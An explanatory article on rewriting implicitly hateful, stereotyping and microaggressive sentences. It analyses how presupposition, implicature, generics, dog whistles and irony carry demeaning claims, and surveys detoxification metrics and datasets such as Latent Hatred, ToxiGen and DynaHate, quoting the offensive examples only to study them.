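# Rewriting implicit hate, stereotypes and microaggressions that contain no offensive words

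## What text detoxification is and what counts as implicit toxicity

Text detoxification is the automatic rewriting of a toxic sentence into a non-toxic one that keeps the rest of its meaning. It is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language, and most work on it deals with comments on social media. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), the web page of a competition between detoxification systems, gives a typical pair in which "delete the page and sh*t up" becomes "delete the page", removing the abuse but keeping the request. In another pair on the page, "He had steel b*lls too!" becomes "he was brave too!", because deleting only the vulgar word would leave "he had steel too!" and lose the compliment.

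Researchers built most detoxifiers for sentences that are offensive because of one or two words. But plenty of demeaning language, which can include stereotypes and backhanded compliments, contains no offensive words, so a system that looks for them will find nothing to change.

### What a rewrite has to do

Researchers usually class detoxification as a form of text style transfer, which means changing a sentence's style, such as its formality or politeness, while keeping its content. In practice the content often changes too. In *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021) cite an earlier system for turning "male" writing into "female" writing, which changed a remark that a beard made someone look like a Viking into one about hair and a mermaid. They argue that detoxification has to preserve meaning more closely than that system did, and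 more closely than a system that turns bad reviews into good ones.

Their formal definition sets out the demands. Let x be the toxic sentence and y the rewrite. A function σ labels a text toxic or neutral, δ measures from 0 to 1 how close two texts are in meaning, and ψ measures from 0 to 1 how fluent a text is. Then y is an acceptable detoxification of x when

σ(y) = neutral, δ(x, y) ≥ t_δ and ψ(y) ≥ t_ψ

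where t_δ and t_ψ are thresholds that the builders of a system set to suit the task. The threshold on meaning cannot be 1. As Dale and colleagues concede, taking the toxicity out of a text always takes some of the meaning with it.

*Detoxifying Text with MARCO* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a better, more careful definition of the task, in which a rewrite should preserve the non-toxic meaning. This assumes that someone can separate the toxic meaning from the non-toxic meaning. That is easy with "delete the page and sh*t up", where anyone can see which part to remove, but the paper lists this step among the limitations of its own method.

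### Explicit and implicit toxicity

Explicit toxicity comes from the words themselves, such as profanity, slurs and direct insults. In *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to rewrite toxic sentences. One worker detoxified "So why would anyone believe this moron?" just by replacing "moron" with "person". A toxicity lexicon, a list of words treated as offensive wherever they occur, can catch this kind of sentence.

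Implicit toxicity is toxicity that a reader must infer, because no word in the sentence is offensive. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021), a study of tweets from American hate groups, gives the example "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white". The reader must infer the claim that people who aren't white make a place worse to live in. According to the study, hate groups use such language partly because they can deny having made the claim, and it also gets them past keyword filters. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) lists some of the devices involved, including presupposition, insinuation, coded language and metaphor.

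Sources differ on how to separate explicit from implicit toxicity. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* counts an unambiguous derogatory statement as explicit even if it contains no slur. PAN classes direct hatred of a group as implicit, along with sarcasm and passive aggression, on the grounds that such a message has no neutral content to save. For a rewriting system, vocabulary is the more useful test because it shows whether there is an offensive word to remove.

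A stereotype is a belief that ascribes a trait or role to people because of the group they belong to. "Women are just naturally better with children" is a mild example that sounds like praise. The speaker states it openly, so a stereotype need not be implicit. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* labels stereotyping and implicitness separately, since a message can contain open hatred and only hint at a stereotype, or the reverse. It also records whether the claim is about every member of the group, most of them, or a supposedly inborn trait. The word "naturally" puts the remark about women in the last category.

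A microaggression is an everyday slight, intended or not, that conveys something demeaning about a person's group. For example, telling a colleague who grew up speaking English "Your English is so good" makes sense only if the speaker took the colleague for a foreigner. In *#ContextMatters*, Comer, Work and colleagues (2021) adopt the psychologist Derald Wing Sue's definition, which also covers unintentional slights, and stress that many microaggressions use positive language. This mattered for their bot, which posted a supportive tweet whenever it detected abuse of a woman running for office. The bot relied on Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer that defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Compliments rarely fit that definition, even when they imply something demeaning.

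Hallinan and colleagues introduce their method with a sentence that shows the difficulty: "You'll be fine! Just talk like a white person". The tone is friendly and the speaker may mean to help, but the advice assumes that white people have a way of talking that brings success, and that talking differently will count against the listener. Hallinan and colleagues say it implies that non-white dialects are not conducive to success. An implied statement is an annotator's plain-language version of what a sentence insinuates about a group. For this sentence, it might read "people who don't sound white won't succeed".

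No single word in "talk like a white person" is offensive, and the phrase could appear in a serious discussion of accent and employment. Hallinan and colleagues offer the rewrite "You'll be fine! Just talk like a good person", which they describe as removing the racial bias while preserving the non-toxic meaning. The rewrite does remove the racial comparison, but it is much less clear that it preserves the meaning, because nobody preparing for an interview could act on the new advice, and it now implies that the listener may not be a good person. If the speaker meant "talk formally", a rewrite could use those words, but it would still imply that the listener's ordinary speech isn't good enough.

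### Who uses rewriting, and how it differs from blocking and steering

One use of detoxification is to offer writers a milder version of a comment before they post it. Dale and colleagues hold that software should only suggest such edits and never change a user's message without consent. *Detoxifying Toxic Communication* (2026) describes such a tool for professional discussions. One module flags texts that need attention, a second rewrites them, and the user sees the original and the new version side by side. Using two modules lets the designers tune each one separately. However, the second module never receives remarks that the first classifies as harmless, and implicitly toxic remarks are very likely to look harmless.

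Moderators are another intended group of users. Platforms typically respond to abuse by blocking the message (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*). *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which is about Tatar, presents automatic rewriting as an alternative to deletion that keeps what the author had to say. Blocking is much simpler because it takes only one yes-or-no decision. If that decision is wrong, the author loses a post. A rewriter has to decide what the author meant, and may leave them with a sentence they never intended if it gets this wrong.

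Software can also clean up a language model's output before a user sees it. Dale and colleagues regard this as a legitimate use for companies that run chatbots, and consent is hardly an issue here. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite toxic prompts and outputs to build training data. Only a small share of the resulting text was still toxic.

Rewriting a model's output is different from steering the model while it writes. Steering raises or lowers the probability of each possible next word to keep the text clean, and any harmless continuation will do. For example, a steered model that has written "You'll be fine! Just" can go on with "be yourself". A rewriter starts from a finished sentence and is also judged on how far its version departs from the original. Dale and colleagues adapted a steering technique to rewriting, as did Hallinan and colleagues.

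### The models inside a detoxifier

A toxicity classifier, one of three kinds of model common in this work, estimates the probability that a text is toxic. It is trained on many examples labelled by people, so what it counts as toxic depends on their labels. Dale and colleagues split about two million such examples in half and trained a classifier on each half. Their system used one classifier to choose among candidate rewrites, and they used the other to score the results, so that the same classifier did not both choose and score the rewrites.

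A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a sentence. The model is trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in space, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the sentences are. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and around 0 if the sentences are unrelated.

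Many detoxifiers hide the offensive word and use a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words, to propose a replacement. Dale and colleagues give the example "this whole article is bullsh*t". One system replaced the offensive word with "compelling", which is fluent and polite but reverses the writer's meaning. The model chose a word that fit the visible text, which didn't show whether the writer liked the article. Dale and colleagues' own system, CondBERT, also compares each candidate with the word it replaces, and it produced "considered incomplete".

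### How the scores work

Four scores appear throughout the literature, and each of the first three corresponds to one of the demands on a rewrite.

- Style accuracy (STA) is the share of rewrites that a toxicity classifier judges non-toxic or, for one rewrite, the probability that it is non-toxic.
- Content similarity (SIM) says how close the rewrite's meaning is to the original's, usually as the cosine between their sentence embeddings.
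- Fluency (FL) says how natural and grammatical the rewrite is.
- The joint score (J) multiplies the other three for each sentence and then averages over all the sentences:

J = mean of (STA × SIM × FL)

How systems rank can depend on whether their scores are combined for each sentence or only after averaging over the test set. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020), which proposed multiplying the scores sentence by sentence, demonstrated this with a deliberately useless system for converting sentences between informal and formal style. The system copied its input 40% of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence in the target style. Averaging each score over the whole test set and then taking the geometric mean of the averages gives this system 58.9 out of 100, narrowly ahead of two serious systems at 58.7 and 58.5.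 Multiplying the scores for each sentence before averaging gives it 7.3, against 20.0 and 18.6 for the serious systems. A copied sentence nearly always fails on style and a random one fails on content, so the products are close to zero.

The components of J vary between evaluations. Logacheva and colleagues measured fluency with a classifier of grammatical acceptability, while the 2024 PAN competition used the overlap of character sequences with a human rewrite. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) replaced that overlap with a measure from machine translation and began comparing the content of each rewrite with a human version as well as with the original. A J of 0.6 can therefore mean different things in different papers.

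The best systems already handle explicit toxicity in English well. When people judged a sample of 100 English texts from PAN's 2024 competition, the human-written rewrites scored 0.88 and three systems scored higher, the best at 0.91. Averaged over all nine languages, people still led by 0.85 to 0.77. But the organisers had restricted the task to explicit toxicity and tried to pick sentences in which some neutral content would remain, so a high score is little evidence of how a system would handle implicit toxicity such as "talk like a white person".

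### The parts of a rewriting system

A detoxifier depends on an assumption, often unstated, about what makes a sentence harmful, and on data in which people have marked that harm. It also needs a way to find the words to change. Older systems look for offensive vocabulary, using a toxicity lexicon or word weights from a classifier. Systems that learn from examples also need a parallel corpus, which pairs toxic sentences with non-toxic rewrites. Hallinan and colleagues locate suspect words by comparing two language models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text, without searching for offensive vocabulary or using a parallel corpus.

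The system then has to write the new sentence. *AMEND* (2026) surveys earlier methods, which range from replacing single words to paraphrasing the whole sentence. Some methods for subtle bias change a sentence's framing or state its implied meaning before rewriting it. Someone must also decide what the rewrite should keep and whether to edit at all, since it may be better to leave the text alone or answer it with counterspeech, a reply to a hateful or stereotyping message. The last part is scoring, which determines what the builders of the next system will try to improve.

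## How a sentence can demean a group without an offensive word

When a harmful sentence has no offensive word, an editor has to work out what else makes it harmful. *Implicitly Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, 2021) sorted 2,500 abusive posts that contained no word from a large lexicon of abusive terms. About 15% portrayed a group as wrongdoers, as in "Muslims are looting old people's homes", and 12% voiced some other stereotype. Jokes made up 9%, nearly all of them from one of the five datasets. The researchers couldn't classify almost a quarter of the posts, often because the abuse depended on a link or picture they didn't have.

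Those categories mostly describe what a post claims. Linguists and philosophers also study how a post can convey a claim without stating it. This matters more for rewriting, because an edit that removes a hint may leave an assumption in place.

### Presupposition

"Women have finally stopped being afraid of technology" sounds like good news. But it presupposes that women used to be afraid of technology, since nobody can stop doing something they never did. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, and it survives negation and questioning. The test is to try both:

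- Women haven't stopped being afraid of technology.
- Have women stopped being afraid of technology?

The first version reverses the news and the second leaves it open, but both still take the earlier fear for granted. A sentence's ordinary consequences don't survive such changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) uses the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts", which implies that the knave did something illegal and presupposes that somebody stole the tarts. "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" still presupposes the theft, but no longer implies that the knave did something illegal.

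Presuppositions also usually survive "if", "maybe", "probably" and "he thinks", and people use many of the same devices to make a remark more tactful. Rewriting the sentence as "Maybe women have stopped being afraid of technology" softens it but keeps the assumption that women were afraid. Changing "afraid" to "wary" only makes the assumption milder. The edit has to remove "stopped", which triggers the presupposition. If the writer was pleased about recruitment, the sentence could become "More women now work in technology".

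Presuppositions are also awkward to challenge. Teaching notes from EGG School (2016), a linguistics summer school, describe a test for them. Someone who hears "John stopped smoking" can object "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that John used to smoke", but it would be odd to object this way to the news that he doesn't smoke now, because that is what the speaker was telling them. The philosopher Rae Langton argues that a presupposition tends to become accepted in a conversation unless a hearer blocks it, for instance by asking "Wait, were women afraid of technology?" That means interrupting someone who was apparently being nice, and many people will let it pass.

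### Implicature

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. "Some of the women on the team are good engineers" suggests that others aren't, because a speaker who thought they all were would normally say so. The speaker can take back an implicature without contradiction, as in "Some of the women on the team are good engineers. In fact, they all are." This distinguishes it from a presupposition. "Women have stopped being afraid of technology" presupposes that they once were, so adding "and they were never afraid of it" creates a contradiction.

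A speaker who only implies something demeaning about a group can take it back or deny having meant it. This is part of the appeal for the hate groups that ElSherief and colleagues studied.

"Some of the women on the team are good engineers" implies that others are not. Replacing "some" with "several", or "good" with "talented", keeps that implication. "All the women on the team are good engineers" removes it, but readers may wonder why the speaker singled out the women. "There are good engineers on the team" avoids both problems.

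A sentence can carry both a presupposition and an implicature, as in ElSherief and colleagues' example, "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white". The presupposition is that the best places are majority white, and it remains in the negated version, "It's a coincidence the best places to live are majority white". The implicature is that white residents make those places good, and a speaker could cancel it by adding "because banks refused for decades to lend to Black families there". The sentence would then criticize the banks but keep the presupposition. An editor that only deleted "It's not a coincidence" would make the sentence worse by leaving "The best places to live are majority white" as a plain assertion.

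### Generic statements

"Girls don't like maths" is a generic, a generalisation about a group with no indication of how many members it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* shows that people's acceptance of a generic depends little on how many members fit it. People accept "ducks lay eggs", although only mature females do, and "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about one tick in a hundred does. Yet they reject "books are paperbacks", even though most books are.

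This is why generics are hard to refute with counterexamples. A father who replies "My daughter loves maths" has refuted "All girls dislike maths", but someone who said "Girls don't like maths" can agree that the daughter is an exception and still believe the generic.

Philosophers have argued that generics also suggest a reason for the pattern. Sally Haslanger argues that even in a society where most women defer to men, the sentence "women are submissive" invites the reader to attribute this to women's nature rather than their circumstances. Sarah-Jane Leslie holds that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, which readily extends a striking or dangerous trait from a few individuals to a whole kind.

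In *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues review the evidence and doubt that generics are uniquely harmful. One influential experiment, by the psychologists Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, used invented animals called lorches. Some participants learned what percentage of lorches had purple feathers and judged whether "Lorches have purple feathers" was true. The percentages at which they accepted it averaged about 69%. Others read only the sentence and guessed that about 96% of lorches had purple feathers. With "most lorches", the two figures were 77% and 78%. If this is right, a generic makes a trait seem more common than the evidence behind it justifies, while "most" doesn't.

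The 69% is an average of all the percentages at which participants called the sentence true, so it is higher than the lowest percentage they would accept. By that method, "at least one rhino has four legs" would appear to require about 50% of rhinos to have four legs. When Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal asked people to set the minimum themselves, "most", "some", "typically" and "usually" also implied higher percentages than they needed to be true. In another study that Neufeld and colleagues cite, people heard either "Zarpies sleep in tall trees", about an invented group of people, or the same sentence with "most Zarpies". Either way, they expected the next Zarpie to sleep in tall trees too, and neither wording made them more likely to think the habit was inborn.

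Adding a quantifier therefore helps a rewriter less than one might hope. "Some girls don't like maths" is a much weaker claim, and the father's daughter no longer counts against it. But it still mentions girls, and a reader will look for a reason. The philosopher Jennifer Saul gives the example "My friend has a friend who's Asian and he's abusive to his wife". This is about one man, but the speaker would hardly have mentioned his ethnicity without thinking it relevant. "One of my pupils doesn't like maths" is safer because it drops both the group and the generalisation. Readers may also forget the quantifier, since people often recall quantified statements as generics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

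Rewording a generalization about a group doesn't remove the stereotype. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) had language models paraphrase stereotypes to test other models for bias. "Women talk a lot" became "Women chatter constantly". Native speakers of four languages checked samples of the paraphrases and accepted more than 90% in each language.

Some generics state a rule instead of describing anyone. Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes (2015), in *What a Loaded Generalization*, call these normative generics. A familiar example is "boys don't cry", which someone might say to a boy precisely because he is crying. Rewriting it as "some boys don't cry" removes the rule, but nobody would have a reason to say the new sentence.

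Removing every generic about a social group would be a mistake. "Women are expected to want children" describes a pressure on women, and the philosopher Katherine Ritchie defends such sentences as a good way to talk about injustice. In experiments that Neufeld and colleagues review, adults and children of five or six also readily explained a generic by people's circumstances when the context suggested that explanation. "Girls don't like maths at this school, because the teacher ignores them" keeps the generic but blames the teacher, though a rewriter could only write this if it had that information about the teacher.

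### Praise that assumes a low expectation

Some compliments demean because of the standard they assume. Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media*, give the example "You're too pretty for a Black girl". The phrase "for a Black girl" implies that Black girls aren't usually pretty, just as "tall for a jockey" implies that jockeys are usually short. Rewriting the sentence as "You're pretty" removes that implication. "You're absolutely stunning for a Black girl" makes it worse, because stronger praise implies greater surprise. A system that tries to make text more positive could easily make this mistake.

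"Your English is so good" is harder to edit because deleting a phrase won't fix it. It is an ordinary compliment to someone who has taken lessons for two years. Said to a colleague who grew up speaking English, it suggests that the speaker expected otherwise, and changing it to "Your English is excellent" wouldn't help. The speaker would have to praise something else, such as how clearly the colleague explained the budget. The sentence alone doesn't show a rewriter which situation applies.

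### Coded references and irony

An allusion works only if the reader has the right background knowledge. Wiegand and colleagues quote the post "I live in Ethiopia. Happy new year 1219!", which mocks Ethiopia as centuries behind. Changing the year to 1319 would keep the insult, but changing the post to "Happy new year from Ethiopia!" would remove it.

A dog whistle is a more political kind of coded reference. Saul distinguishes messages that insiders recognise and outsiders miss from messages that influence people who don't notice them. In American politics, "inner city" can bring Black people to mind without mentioning race, and Saul argues that such a phrase loses much of its power once somebody points this out. Changing "inner-city" to "urban" in "I don't want my kids at an inner-city school" only swaps one code for another. If the parent is worried about class sizes, "I don't want my kids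 in a class of 35" would remove the reference to race. But "inner-city" can also simply describe where the school is, in which case there is no coded reference to remove.

Ironic speakers say the opposite of what they think. Wiegand and colleagues' example is "It's always fun watching sports with a woman in the room", which implies that women spoil it. The speaker could cancel that implication by adding "my sister's commentary is hilarious", so it behaves like an implicature. Replacing "fun" with "enjoyable" leaves the sarcasm intact. Deleting "with a woman in the room" removes the slight but turns the complaint into a cheerful remark about sport. If the writer dislikes people talking during the match, the rewrite should state that.

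### Verbs that assign power or blame

"Her husband lets her work" implies that she needs his permission and that he does her a favour by giving it. The negated sentence, "Her husband doesn't let her work", still assumes his authority over her, so that authority is another presupposition. "Her husband kindly allows her to work" keeps the presupposition, while "She works" removes it by making her the subject and leaving him out.

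In more hostile text, the group is usually the agent, the one performing the action. In *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*, Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2022) checked 200 abusive sentences from each of two datasets and found that the group was the agent in 80% and 84% of them. They also looked for verbs that present their agent as a wrongdoer. They gave crowd workers 500 negative verbs and asked them to use each in a sentence that showed an invented people doing wrong. Most of the workers succeeded with 165 of the verbs, but not with verbs such as "grieve".

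One of the abusive sentences in the study is "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms". No one would list "fabricate" in a toxicity lexicon, but that word alone makes the sentence an accusation. Replacing it with "make up" keeps the accusation, and so does reordering the sentence to put the symptoms first. Replacing it with "report" removes the accusation, but also removes the claim the writer wanted to make.

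A sentence can also demean a group by presenting an act as the group's habit. Wiegand and colleagues contrast "Muslims are vandalising Hindu temples every day", which describes a habit, with a headline about Muslims vandalising newspaper offices in the Indian state of Odisha, which describes a single event. They consider reports of single events less likely to be abusive, though such reports can still be slanted or false. If a sentence is based on an actual event, adding the place and date would therefore remove the generalisation.

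### Microaggressions and the dispute over them

The concept of a microaggression cuts across all these devices because it depends on what a remark conveys to its target. The psychiatrist Chester Pierce coined the word in 1970, and Derald Wing Sue and colleagues made it widely known with a 2007 article in *American Psychologist*. They divided microaggressions into three kinds:

- Microassaults are deliberate, such as using a slur or serving a white customer first on purpose.
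- Microinsults are rude or demeaning, often without the speaker realising it. An example is asking a Black employee "How did you get your job?" in a way that suggests they didn't earn it.
- Microinvalidations deny or dismiss a person's experience or identity. Sue and colleagues include "I don't see colour" and praising an American-born Asian American's English.

A word list can catch some microassaults but will miss most other microaggressions. Sue's definition, which Comer and colleagues quote, also covers nonverbal slights such as clutching a bag when a Black man walks past, and a text rewriter cannot address those.

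The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld challenged this research in *Microaggressions: Strong Claims, Inadequate Evidence* (2017). He accepted that subtle slights happen, but argued that the concept was too vaguely defined to measure. He also objected that studies relied on reports from people who felt slighted. Such reports mix what the speaker did with how the hearer took it, and some people are quicker than others to see hostility in an ambiguous remark. He recommended dropping the term and suspending microaggression training until there was better evidence.

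Sue replied that the experience of the people on the receiving end is itself evidence. Monnica Williams, also a psychologist, gave a more detailed answer in *Microaggressions: Clarification, Evidence, and Impact* (2020). Williams defined microaggressions as deniable acts of racism that reinforce stereotypes and unfair social norms, and argued that people from the affected groups largely agree on what counts as one. Williams also cited a study of white students in which those who said they were more likely to make such remarks scored higher on measures of racial prejudice. This answers the complaint about hearers' reports well, because the evidence comes from potential speakers. But a correlation across people doesn't show what any particular speaker meant.

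Lilienfeld's objection matters more to a rewriting system for some sentences than for others. Anyone can apply the negation test to "Women have finally stopped being afraid of technology" and find the assumption, whether or not a listener took offence. "Your English is so good" has no equivalent test, so a system has to rely on annotators' judgments. Annotators can disagree even about text that a classifier is confident about. Comer and colleagues had three people judge 55 tweets that Perspective had scored above 0.9 for toxicity. The three judges' agreement was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, although their instructions were deliberately minimal.

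### The smallest edits

The edits below remove the implied claim and change as little else as possible. Several also change what the writer meant, and some need facts that a rewriter would have to get from the writer.

| Carrier | Example | Implied claim | Smallest edit that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "Women have finally stopped being afraid of technology" | Women used to be afraid of technology | "More women now work in technology" |
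| Implicature | "Some of the women on the team are good engineers" | Other women on the team aren't | "There are good engineers on the team" |
| Generic | "Girls don't like maths" | Disliking maths is part of being a girl | "One of my pupils doesn't like maths" |
| Praise with a low expectation | "You're too pretty for a Black girl" | Black girls aren't usually pretty | "You're pretty" |
| Allusion | "I live in Ethiopia. Happy new year 1219!" | Ethiopia is centuries behind | "Happy new year from Ethiopia!" |
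| Dog whistle | "I don't want my kids at an inner-city school" | Black children are bad company | "I don't want my kids in a class of 35" |
| Irony | "It's always fun watching sports with a woman in the room" | Women spoil watching sport | "I don't enjoy watching sports when people talk" |
| Verb that makes a person passive | "Her husband lets her work" | A wife needs her husband's permission | "She works" |
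| Verb that accuses | "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms" | Women lie about their health | "Women report menopausal symptoms" |

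## The datasets of implicit hate, stereotypes and microaggressions

Ideally, a model would learn to rewrite sentences like "Girls don't like maths" from thousands of examples, each paired with a version that drops the stereotype and keeps the rest of what the writer meant. The main datasets of implicit toxicity contain the sentences but not the rewrites, because researchers built them to train and test detectors. They are still useful for rewriting because all of them can help train a toxicity classifier, some state what each sentence implies, and two describe the situation in which someone said it.

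### Posts with the implied meaning written out

ElSherief and colleagues built Latent Hatred, a collection of tweets, by starting from hate groups instead of hateful words. They took the eight largest ideological families of American hate groups tracked by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, and chose the three accounts with the most followers in each. The timelines of these accounts contained about 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017. The researchers kept tweets with words typical of each ideology, then removed any that an existing classifier labelled offensive or that contained a term from two lists of swear words and hate terms.

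Three crowd workers judged each remaining tweet. By majority vote they found 933 explicitly hateful, 4,909 implicitly hateful and 13,291 not hateful. Sorting the implicit tweets into classes was too hard for crowd workers, who agreed less than 30% of the time in trials, so three trained research assistants did it. Some classes turned out to be rare, and the team topped them up with tweets that their own classifier had picked out and with posts from other datasets. The final version has 22,584 posts. Of these, 6,346 are implicit hate, nearly all in six classes:

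- White grievance (24%) presents the majority as the real victims of racism, as in "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist".
- Incitement (20%) celebrates the power of the writer's own group or praises known hate groups and ideologies such as Nazism.
- Stereotypes and misinformation (18%) tie a group to crime or terrorism, or deny events such as the Holocaust.
- Inferiority (14%) ranks one group below another. The tweet about "the best places to live" belongs here.
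- Irony (13%) includes "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans", which insinuates that Disney hires only foreigners.
- Threats (10%) include threats to people's rights, such as "All immigration of non-whites should be ended".

For each implicit post, two annotators named the target group and wrote an implied statement in a fixed pattern, such as "mexicans are incompetent". For the post "black people only seem to thrive in white countries. how strange", an annotator wrote "black people can't survive without white people".

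Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) had already collected implied statements of this kind in *Social Bias Frames*, along with other judgments. Their annotators said whether a post was offensive, intended to offend or lewd, and whether it targeted a group or only an individual. If it targeted a group, they named the group, wrote down the stereotype and said whether the writer seemed to belong to the group. One post begins "My problem with Korean artists: I dont know how to pronounce your name". The dataset labels it as offensive but not intended to offend, with "Korean folks" as the target and "have weird names" as the implied statement.

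The collection has 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, each annotated by three people. The annotators wrote about 34,000 distinct pairs of a group and an implied statement. Many of the posts come from forums for offensive jokes, and ElSherief and colleagues found that 31% of the collection consists of questions that set up a mean joke. Such jokes are poor material for a rewriter because their whole point is to demean a group, so removing the demeaning part leaves nothing.

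An implied statement shows a rewriter what to remove, and a person or a model can then check whether the new sentence still implies it. But it doesn't show what to keep. The writer of the Korean post apparently finds some names hard to pronounce, which is harmless to admit, and the implied statement "Korean folks have weird names" leaves that out. Someone would have to work that out from the post.

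### Text written to fool a classifier

Posts from hate groups and joke forums mostly mention minorities to attack them. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites a count in which over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people in the Social Bias Frames dataset are toxic. A classifier trained on such posts can learn to treat the word "Jewish" itself as a sign of toxicity. To avoid this, Hartvigsen and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, with roughly equal numbers meant to be toxic and harmless for each group.

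They did this by showing GPT-3 examples. For each group they collected 20 to 50 harmless sentences, at first from blogs and news articles, and a similar set of implicitly toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They enlarged each set by giving some of its sentences to GPT-3 and adding the best of what it wrote. Each prompt listed five sentences drawn at random from one set, each after a hyphen, and ended with an extra hyphen. GPT-3 continued the list with another sentence of the same sort.

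Most of the dataset comes from these prompts alone. For another 14,174 statements the team added a method called ALICE, which brings a toxicity classifier into the choice of each word. It scores a possible next word w as

score(w) = λ_L · log p_LM(w | text so far) + λ_C · log p_CLF(text so far + w)

Here p_LM is the probability GPT-3 assigns to the word, and p_CLF is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label for the text including that word. The wrong label is "harmless" for a toxic prompt and "toxic" for a harmless one. The weights λ_L and λ_C were both 0.5. ALICE keeps the ten best partial sentences at each step, so it tends to produce fluent text that the classifier misjudges.

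In the main human check, three people rated each of 792 statements. Most of a statement's raters thought a human had written it in 90.5% of cases. Raters judged about 30% of the statements toxic and labelled 94.5% of those as hate speech. In a larger check of 8,960 statements, people found only 58% of those from toxic prompts to be toxic, or 67% with ALICE. A system trained on the prompt labels will therefore learn to "detoxify" many sentences that most readers would find harmless.

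The team also generated sentences from 62 toxic prompts with and without ALICE. The average toxicity rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.97 with ALICE and 3.75 without it. The two sentences for each prompt have only the prompt in common, so they are not a toxic sentence and its less toxic rewrite.

Hartvigsen and colleagues also trained a classifier on the 8,960 human-rated statements and released its predictions for the whole dataset to help correct some wrong labels. They separately trained HateBERT, an existing hate speech classifier, on the prompt labels and measured how often it ranked a toxic text above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Training raised this from 0.57 to 0.96 on ToxiGen's own test set but only from 0.60 to 0.67 on Latent Hatred. A detoxifier that relies on such a classifier could therefore do very well on ToxiGen and still leave a real hate group's tweets unchanged.

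To build DynaHate, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, had 20 trained annotators write sentences to fool a classifier, using a web page that showed how the model classified each one. The team retrained the model on the new sentences after each of the first three rounds. The four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. The share of entries that fooled the model fell from 55% in the first round to 28% in the last. Over the whole project, implicit abuse, which the team called animosity, fooled the model 46% of the time, compared with 18% for threats.

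From the second round on, half of the entries were edits of other entries. Annotators made about 15,000 of these edits, each changing a sentence just enough to turn it from hateful to harmless or the reverse. They are the closest thing to rewrites in the six datasets, but nobody asked the annotators to keep the writer's point. Common edits were to replace "black people" with "the local council", or to negate an attack, as in "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". A detoxifier trained on these edits would change the target of the writer's complaint or reverse the writer's opinion.

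### Remarks with a speaker and a listener

Whether "Your English is so good" is a slight depends on who says it to whom. The website microaggressions.com asks people who felt slighted for the story, the context and how the remark made them feel. In *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild*, Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues (2019) gathered 2,934 of these accounts, mostly about gender or race, and sorted 1,300 of them into four themes. One theme covers remarks that attribute a stereotype to someone. Another, which they call teaming, includes remarks that play down the target's experience, such as "It was just a joke! You're too sensitive."

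The accounts come from the hearer, often from memory, and never include the speaker's explanation. This is a weakness for rewriting, because a rewriter needs to know what the speaker was trying to say, and the hearer may not know.

People also remember some remarks better than others. To find unreported microaggressions, Breitfeller and colleagues searched Reddit forums where gender was a common topic. Only 6 of 200 random posts were microaggressions. The team expected women and non-binary people to find sexist microaggressions more offensive than men would, so they trained one classifier to predict that gap and another to predict offensiveness alone. The two performed about equally well and together found 13 microaggressions in 120 posts. Stereotypes appeared in about half of the 59 gender-related self-reports used for comparison but hardly ever in the Reddit posts, where treating women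 as objects was much more common. The comparison is rough because it includes only 19 microaggressions from Reddit, but it suggests that a rewriter trained on self-reports would have to handle rather different sentences online.

*COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) adds the missing context to 13,000 offensive statements from ToxiGen. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 invented three contexts for each statement, each with a situation, a speaker and a listener. It then filled in seven fields for each combination: the speaker's intent, the target group, the difference in power, the implied meaning, the listener's likely emotional reaction, the likely longer-term effect and the type of offence. For "All Asian people are great at maths", said by a teacher to Asian pupils, the longer-term effect is "feeling like they have to work harder". The dataset has 32,582 records. Three people checked each of 567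 explanations, and at least two of the three judged 97% of them likely. However, the annotators' own suggestions for the implied meaning tended to be better, since the model sometimes just reused words from the statement.

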